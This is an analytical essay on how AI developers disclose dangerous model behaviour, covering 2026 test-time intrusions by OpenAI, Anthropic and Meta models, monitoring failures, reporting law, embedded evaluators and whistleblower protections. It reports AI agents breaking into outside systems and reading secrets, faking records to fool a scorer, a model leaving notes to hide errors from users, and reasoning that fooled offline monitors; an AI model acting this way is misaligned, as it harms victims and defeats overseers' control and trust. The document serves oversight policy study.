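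The same problem affects automated readers. Anthropic ran its new offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, on the old incidents. They missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. The offline monitors' failure fits Tafveez's earlier finding that agents' explanations were a poor guide to why they skipped a safety check.

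Anthropic's promise to share its Risk Reports with at least 200 employees could not have revealed these intrusions before someone found them. A rule requiring a company to tell staff about test results would need to define what counts as a result and specify whether the company must search its records for signs of trouble as well as circulate its summaries.

### Meta's disclosure

The technology news site The Information first reported Meta's case, and Meta then confirmed it, according to Fortune (2026). The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular had again left an internet connection open by mistake, and that the model exploited a flaw in another company's service. The Information identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1.

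It is unclear whether Meta found the intrusion by searching its own records or heard about it from Irregular, which had begun its own investigation after Anthropic's discovery. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) asked when Meta had detected the activity, when it had told the victim, whether it had notified any federal agency, and whether there had been earlier cases it had not disclosed. She asked for answers by 7 September, but no law entitled her to them.

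### Overload or wilful ignorance

Anthropic searched only after a rival's failure had become public, which looks suspicious. The timing is consistent with a company that preferred not to know, but also with one that had never thought of the question until OpenAI's announcement made it clear exactly what to look for.

Companies had some earlier reason to look. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies. But Anthropic believed its test environments had no internet connection, and few people check whether a computer they believe is offline has been used to break into outside systems. Before July, Anthropic clearly had an easy way to look and arguably had a reason to, but there is little sign that it preferred not to know, so the case for wilful ignorance is weak.

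Anthropic's handling of its findings supports the same conclusion. It told victims who had noticed nothing, published the incidents, widened the search and replaced its first explanation with a less flattering one. This evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had acted at a time of less scrutiny. By late July, a victim who discovered an intrusion later could have accused the company of hiding it. Disclosing after OpenAI was also less embarrassing than disclosing first, and Anthropic's July report listed several ways its incidents were milder than OpenAI's.

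Amazon and Kairos still hadn't fixed their face-analysis programs six months after their rivals' bad results came out, whereas Anthropic responded to a rival's bad news in two days. Much of the difference is probably that checking was easier for Anthropic, which already had the records and an AI system to read them. Anthropic also had more to lose, because the harm was to outside organisations that could sue.

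OpenAI's case is different because its staff looked more than once, and what they saw didn't lead the company to stop. That seems closer to overload, or to a habit of treating odd behaviour in a hacking test as normal, than to any kind of ignorance.

If unread records are mostly a problem of attention, changing the default should help, as it did in Grossman's experiment. OpenAI has since changed its default so that monitors page security staff and researchers about severe alerts, and they must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The test on 27 June continued because nobody thought it needed to stop. Under the new rule, it would stop unless somebody could show that it was safe to continue, much as Anthropic's rule for Claude Opus 4 required stronger safeguards while doubt remained. The rule helps only if the monitor raises an alert and grades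 it as severe.

### Why the law didn't clearly require any of this

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report the breach. They work at LawAI, a research institute on AI law. New York and Illinois define a reportable incident exactly as California does, and the breach caused none of the physical harm or enormous damage that most of the definition requires. That leaves the clause on deceptive models, which has three conditions:

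- **Deception.** In July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. Wijk and colleagues have since found that agents worked on faking their own records, and that about 7% of the records they examined contained some successful faking. But OpenAI says that the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, with little sign that they were trying to fool people.
- **No test designed to provoke it.** This condition probably holds, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking and not escape or deception.
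- **Materially greater catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest to meet, because the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage. One could reply that hundreds of agents cooperating to attack a real company is itself a sign of greater risk.

Anthropic's incidents fit the definition even less well, since the company found no attempt to conceal them. A developer also has to investigate an event quite thoroughly to tell whether it is reportable, even though reports are meant to start investigations. California's deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so it never starts if the developer doesn't read its logs.

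Other American laws leave the same gap. According to a Reuters explainer on CNA, no federal law generally requires developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet caused concrete harm. Listed companies must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days if it matters to investors, and state laws require notice when a breach exposes personal data. An intrusion into a small outside firm during a test would often trigger neither requirement.

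Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected or alarming behaviour before anybody is hurt, with short notices first and details later. They also worry about the words "any assessment" in California's law, and to address this they would set a minimum standard for the assessments.

### What developers could disclose about internal models

The breach involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so no launch report would have covered it. An earlier draft of California's law would have made developers' regular reports on internal use public, but the legislature dropped that requirement after companies opposed it, according to Transformer. Developers instead send the reports confidentially to a state office, where a single AI science adviser reviews them.

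In April 2026, three months before the breach, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* had proposed what such reports should contain. It lists four kinds of information:

| Category | Examples of what developers would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | scores on tests of AI research skill, and the share of computing that goes to internal models |
| Usage | how long models work without human steering, and how many changes to the training process an expert reviews |
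| Safeguards | what monitoring exists, and how hard the company has tried to defeat it |
| Governance | which uses the company forbids, who has access, and what it will do if it sees worrying behaviour |

The public would get summaries, and regulators or trusted outsiders would get the sensitive details. Those details would be restricted partly to protect trade secrets and partly because a full description of the safeguards could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade them. Developers would report test scores at least every 90 days.

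The last two rows are the most relevant to what went wrong at OpenAI. In an honest safeguards entry, OpenAI would have reported that monitors read the models' reasoning in much of the training and coding work but not in hacking tests, and a competent reader would probably have asked why. To fill in the governance row, OpenAI would have had to decide in advance what its on-call staff should do if agents were using a forbidden message board.

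The proposal covers models that do sensitive work inside the company, such as writing code for research or evaluating other models. It might not cover a prototype that is only being tested, and the model that led the attack was an experimental one under evaluation. Regulators who adopted the list would need to extend it to models under test, which often have the fewest safeguards.

### What OpenAI changed and why

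OpenAI's main changes came in several stages:

| When | What OpenAI did | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| 20–25 July | Blocked ExploitGym, shut down the family of models behind the attack and restricted access to their files | It had discovered the breach |
| August | Paused some training for two weeks, held back its largest run, and required monitoring of tool-using training and tests for its strongest models | The breach was public, and early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattack |
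| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| By November | Ended live internet access in frontier training, built a central system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, and required a safety review before staff use a new model | Both incidents, and California's investigation |

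OpenAI describes the September pause and the November controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

The harm itself probably explains the July changes, since OpenAI began them on 20 July, the day before its announcement. OpenAI also had a selfish reason to act quickly, because the agents had broken into its own cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A model that helps a stranger make a pathogen doesn't threaten its developer in this way, so these changes are weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond to a bad result on biological weapons.

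Most of the changes came before California sued on 16 November, so the lawsuit can't have caused them. The prospect of legal action could have, since Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI by late August. A company that has been subpoenaed has good reason to announce new safeguards, and the dates don't show whether the changes came from this motive or from concern about another breach.

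Public pressure seems to matter less than the seriousness of the incident. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its July discoveries and a further case in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test (Nolan, 2026). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and the reassigned teams could return only after meeting set security criteria (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Meta also faced headlines and a senator's letter, but its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said in an interview that it had not needed to pause any work, though it had spent more on safety (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026).

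Disclosure had its clearest effect on other companies. Anthropic states that it began its search because of OpenAI's announcement, and the search led directly to Anthropic halting its hacking tests and adding new monitoring. Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The company can't be sure that the lower rate would hold outside a simulation, but it now tests for this behaviour before release, which it didn't do before it read the logs. These changes followed from voluntary announcements, so they don't show what mandatory disclosure would do. A legal duty to report such incidents even before they cause harm might have led Anthropic to search sooner, if OpenAI's GitHub incident had become public in May.

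The September pause is the best sign that OpenAI now responds differently to warnings. In early July, after agents had taken over an internal server, it resumed testing within two days. In September, a model gained only limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped its most important work for eleven days. New monitoring and clearer rules about who can stop a run could explain the change, as could knowing that California was investigating. OpenAI's staff had probably also become more alarmed by such warnings after July, regardless of the rules.

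The lawsuit may affect the next disclosure more than it affected these changes. California alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI had already published a timeline of the warnings its staff saw and conceded that some "could have triggered an earlier response", which makes the state's case easier to argue. The suit may be justified, and it gives developers a reason to act on warnings sooner, but it may also lead their lawyers to recommend shorter reports.

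## Outside evaluators and employees who report concerns

A company can hide less by shortening a report if someone outside the company can read the records behind it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar point in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he promised to bring outside evaluators into the company. Anthropic's system cards and risk reports already ran to hundreds of pages, but he conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The blogger Brittney Ball (2026) picked out that line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* because she grades AI companies' documents and often finds that long ones are incomplete.

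Employees could also supply missing information, since they see far more than any report contains. But evaluators depend on the developer for access and employees depend on it for their jobs, which limits what either group can do when it finds a problem.

### How an embedded assessment works

In an embedded assessment, evaluators usually work in the developer's offices and can use its internal systems, question its staff and read its documents. Most earlier outside testers reached models only through a remote connection, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. They could see what a model would do, but not whether the company's monitors would catch a misbehaving agent or whether anybody read the alerts. Inspectors already work on site at banks, nuclear plants and meat plants.

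Under every arrangement so far, the developer's staff learn the findings before the public does. The evaluators write a full report, the developer reads it and asks for redactions, and the public gets the redacted version. In the principles for assessors that it issued in September, OpenAI asked for time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

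This order helps because a developer that knows when a finding will be published has a deadline for fixing the problem, as the face-analysis companies did when Buolamwini and Gebru showed them their results early. The deadline disappears if the developer can stop publication. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* therefore recommends that evaluators keep editorial control, and that the developer publish a plan listing the recommendations it will adopt. Such a plan would let outsiders check the fifth step, revision, which they can rarely do now.

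In an early, small trial in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. The six-day investigation of the Hugging Face breach was harder. The evaluators couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they handed much of the reading to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that one of the evaluators, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. So a few evaluators with excellent access could still miss a lot.

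### Different terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman both promised embedded evaluators on 12 September, and Altman used the phrase "employee-like access". Their companies then signed quite different agreements. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what its own risk-assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

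In November OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which looks for models that secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how models behave; and Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside them. Apollo and Transluce have described their terms in some detail. Transluce's are in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces much of Apollo's announcement. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic's terms.

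| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | ongoing | four months | six weeks |
| Subject | risks, incidents and safety practices | whether models work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Talking to staff | employees may share as they would with a colleague | only employees OpenAI has authorised | only researchers OpenAI has approved |
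| What the developer may withhold | customer data, lawyers' advice, model architecture | anything it considers infeasible or risky to share, or intellectual property | anything beyond the agreed access |
| What it may redact | narrow categories fixed in advance | confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may say about limits | whether the redactions were justified | how redactions and refusals affected its conclusions | what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that mattered |

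Anthropic's terms are better for the evaluator in almost every respect, but only METR has them. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can publish without permission. Those in the bottom tier, including SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio's findings warrant care because a detailed result could help somebody make a weapon, but the approval requirement also lets Anthropic block publication about the kind of danger that weighed most in its decision on Claude Opus 4.

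OpenAI's terms are narrower, and Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. But the evaluators' right to describe the limits on their work still matters. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, outsiders can't tell silent firms apart, but if Transluce can report that OpenAI refused its request for a set of records, the refusal becomes public even though the records don't. METR and Redwood didn't have this right when they reviewed OpenAI's monitoring over the summer.

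Transluce has a more serious restriction, because it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some directors will see them. It's up to OpenAI whether engineers who work with the model will see them too.

METR's first assignment at OpenAI covers misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. METR can choose its priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the assignment covers less than METR had proposed. Goodfire's arrangement looks the least independent. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models, and thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work. But it may change models faster than the other three, because the findings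 go directly to people who can fix the faults.

As thezvi points out, none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety framework. In California, the Midas Project has mostly done that checking. Illinois' law goes further than California's by requiring large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with it.

There are reasonable arguments for starting small. Evaluators often work with several developers, and companies worry that evaluators could pass secrets to a rival. OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce already plans a second assessment with broader access in early 2027. But unlike a bank, which can't send its examiners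 away, a developer can decline to invite back an evaluator whose report it dislikes.

### A dispute over what Apollo may see

Apollo is trying to establish four things about OpenAI's models:

- training didn't encourage them to undermine their overseers
- demanding tests can't provoke them into it
- they haven't tried it during internal use
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

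According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has disclosed that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising later versions of itself to hide errors from users.

In early December, less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, publicly complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, to its transcripts and monitors, and to staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so it is hard to say who is right.

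Nightingale, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, expects Apollo to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Simple arithmetic supports this worry. If one training run in five taught a model to work against its overseers, an evaluator who saw a single run, picked at random, would miss the problem 80% of the time. OpenAI's largest run isn't a random pick and may be the most likely to reveal a problem, but a clean result there would still be weak evidence about the other runs, and it wouldn't show how the models behaved when staff used them.

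An inconclusive report could still be useful if Apollo explains what it couldn't see. But readers may remember only that independent assessors spent four months inside OpenAI and raised no alarm.

### What followed METR's reviews

METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk claims before it had desks at the company. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, on the danger that Anthropic's models could automate AI research. The review came in two versions, and the second covered changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the report. METR's comments probably improved the report, but there's no sign that they changed a model. Separately, that spring, METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing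 important to its conclusions.

The October review was more critical. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their makers' wishes. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

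That last finding is a strong argument for embedded assessments, because people who read only the public report would have been more reassured than METR was. METR's reason for agreeing also matters. If a model is safe because it isn't very capable, that conclusion applies only until the next model arrives.

According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), METR reported in early November that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as last year. METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up, so even "narrow" categories of redaction can evidently remove a great deal. Five days after METR's report, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated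 progress.

At the end of the month, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. These changes look like what a critical review should produce, but the dates cast doubt on that explanation. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic's securities filing of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, to protect the model from theft.

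The filing came before METR's November findings and only six days after its October review, which wasn't about theft, so METR probably didn't cause the delay. Its review may be one reason Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* gives better alignment as a purpose alongside better security, though. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted it. Tech Trenches also complains that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm either date. METR's embedded team presumably could, and that use for evaluators has little to do with testing models.

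OpenAI is a clearer case of a developer making changes after a test result. Over the summer, METR and Redwood found gaps in its monitoring of internal agents, and it now monitors every reinforcement learning run of its most capable models. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators hadn't verified OpenAI's repairs and that the company was already expanding the system during their review. OpenAI received a 61-page report, which the staff who ran the monitoring needed, while the public got a broad summary.

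### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators need employees to tell them where to look. Sydney Von Arx, who founded Nightingale, told NPR that staff "help you find your blind spots". Apollo's terms with OpenAI make this harder. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before talking substantively with them. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Von Arx says none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where the warnings about GPT-4o's flattery first appeared. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally.

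These rules followed a dispute about this kind of conversation. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the two outside organisations that investigated the Hugging Face breach. Korbak said OpenAI objected to Korbak's way of communicating with METR, even though the job required talking to METR.

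Both sides describe a dispute over information, which in Korbak's case went to an outside evaluator. They disagree about whether the researchers broke a rule and whether that was the real reason for dismissing them. Outsiders can't settle either question without seeing the messages. OpenAI has a legitimate need to control what information leaves the company, and a developer that couldn't enforce its confidentiality rules would probably host fewer evaluators.

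It may not matter much to the remaining colleagues which account is right. The three said in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had chilled open disagreement about safety. They have a grievance, and nobody has measured the effect, but it is plausible. Employees who don't know which message broke the rules will tend to avoid some permitted ones too, so a company can discourage far more speech than its rules forbid, even if it dismissed people for good reasons.

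Balesni later described watching outside auditors negotiate that week over small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why this was happening when Altman had already promised employee-like access. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was now quietly withdrawing. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Karl Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, used the dismissals to argue against self-regulation.

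### What the law protects

California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The company must also give employees who use the required anonymous channel monthly updates on what it has done about their reports.

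The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. In the invented story of the company nine days from launch, the biologist who ran the exercise would qualify. The engineer who read the report and asked at the weekly meeting whether the launch was still on probably wouldn't, and contractors wouldn't either. Other Californian employees can still use the state's general whistleblower law, but that mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, and launching a dangerous model may be legal.

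SB 53 also protects only disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The list doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. The law would therefore give little help to an employee punished for telling an evaluator too much, even if the employee worked on safety. A state that wanted embedded assessments to work could add evaluators to the list.

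The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more people, protecting contractors as well as employees. It would also cover reports that a company had failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger, whether or not the company had broken a law. Employees couldn't sign these rights away. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January.

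Besides Anthropic's anonymous channel, OpenAI has had a published policy on raising concerns and an anonymous hotline since 2024. There seems to be little public evidence on whether staff know about these channels or trust them. Anonymity also protects staff less when the concern is technical. If only five people ran a test, a detailed complaint about it narrows the possible authors to those five.

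### What an employee stands to lose

The most obvious pressure is financial, because employees at AI companies often hold shares and may lose some of them if they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI's terms allowed it to revoke stock options it had already granted and required employees to keep silent. Altman said the company had removed those clauses so that staff could feel comfortable raising concerns, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. A company can use such clauses to discourage criticism, in contracts that most people never read closely.

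Suppose an engineer would lose $2 million in shares if she were dismissed, and she thinks objecting to a launch carries a 10% risk of dismissal. Objecting costs her $200,000 on average. If she also thinks it has a 5% chance of delaying the launch, she is in effect paying $4 million per delay. If 40 colleagues object with her, the company can hardly dismiss them all, and the launch is much more likely to be delayed. This is a reason to tell many people at once.

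Owning shares doesn't always give employees a reason to favour launching. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and they rose by about 7% on the morning that its training delay made headlines. Tech Trenches warns that index funds were due to buy the shares that day, so the rise may have had nothing to do with the delay. Still, it suggests that a six-week delay needn't hurt employees who own shares, though a cancelled product might.

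Confidentiality rules can make a warning less convincing. An employee who says publicly that a model worries her, but can't describe the test, sounds like she has a grudge. If she does describe it, she may breach her contract, and if the test is biological, she may also help an attacker. Frances Haugen could persuade the public about Meta because she took internal documents with her. When the documents describe dangerous capabilities, it would be much safer to show them privately to someone trustworthy, such as a regulator or an embedded evaluator.

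Loyalty is harder to measure. Delaying a launch disappoints colleagues who have worked towards it for months, and people who bring unwelcome facts aren't popular. Some of the informers in the experiment by Grossman, Hua and colleagues lost their bonuses for doing so.

Belief in the mission may be the strongest pressure on employees at a company like Anthropic, and it can either encourage or discourage objections. People who joined because they worry about AI should be quick to object to a dangerous model. But many of them also believe the world is better off if a careful company leads. In his September essay, Amodei describes the company's aim as building carefully while succeeding commercially, so that rivals compete on safety. An employee who accepts this can read a bad test result and conclude that slowing down would only help a less careful company. More disclosure wouldn't change that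 conclusion, but a promise by several companies to slow down together might.

### When telling staff makes a difference

An employee who learns of a danger can refuse to continue, persuade someone with authority, or leave. If she can't realistically do any of these, telling her about the danger changes little except how she feels about her work.

Refusing works best when the company has given someone the power to stop work. The OpenAI staff who receive severe alerts now have that power, and they don't need courage to use it because stopping is the default. If an ordinary engineer refuses to work on a launch, somebody else will probably do the work.

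Whether managers listen to a concern depends a lot on what they would lose by agreeing. OpenAI's managers listened to staff about Replika and GPT-6.1 Astra, where they had less to lose, but not to the testers who disliked the GPT-4o update, which users preferred. Managers can't dismiss an objection so easily when they have to answer it in writing and know that the board will read both the objection and the answer. Anthropic's process comes close to this, though the board usually sees the criticism only after the decision.

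Resigning is partly a way for employees to be heard. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, left OpenAI in 2024 and said publicly that it hadn't kept its pledge to give 20% of its computing power to safety work. Sam Altman, the chief executive, soon reaffirmed the pledge, but that was easy to do and didn't show that OpenAI would keep it. The threat of a mass departure is far more powerful. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit unless he was reinstated, and he was back within days. No AI company's staff has yet made a threat on anything like that scale to stop a model.

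That power may also be shrinking. Companies listen to engineers partly because they are expensive to replace, but as AI agents take over more of the coding and research, losing one hurts a company less than it did in 2023. Any effect of disclosure to staff that depends on their ability to quit will probably weaken as the models improve.
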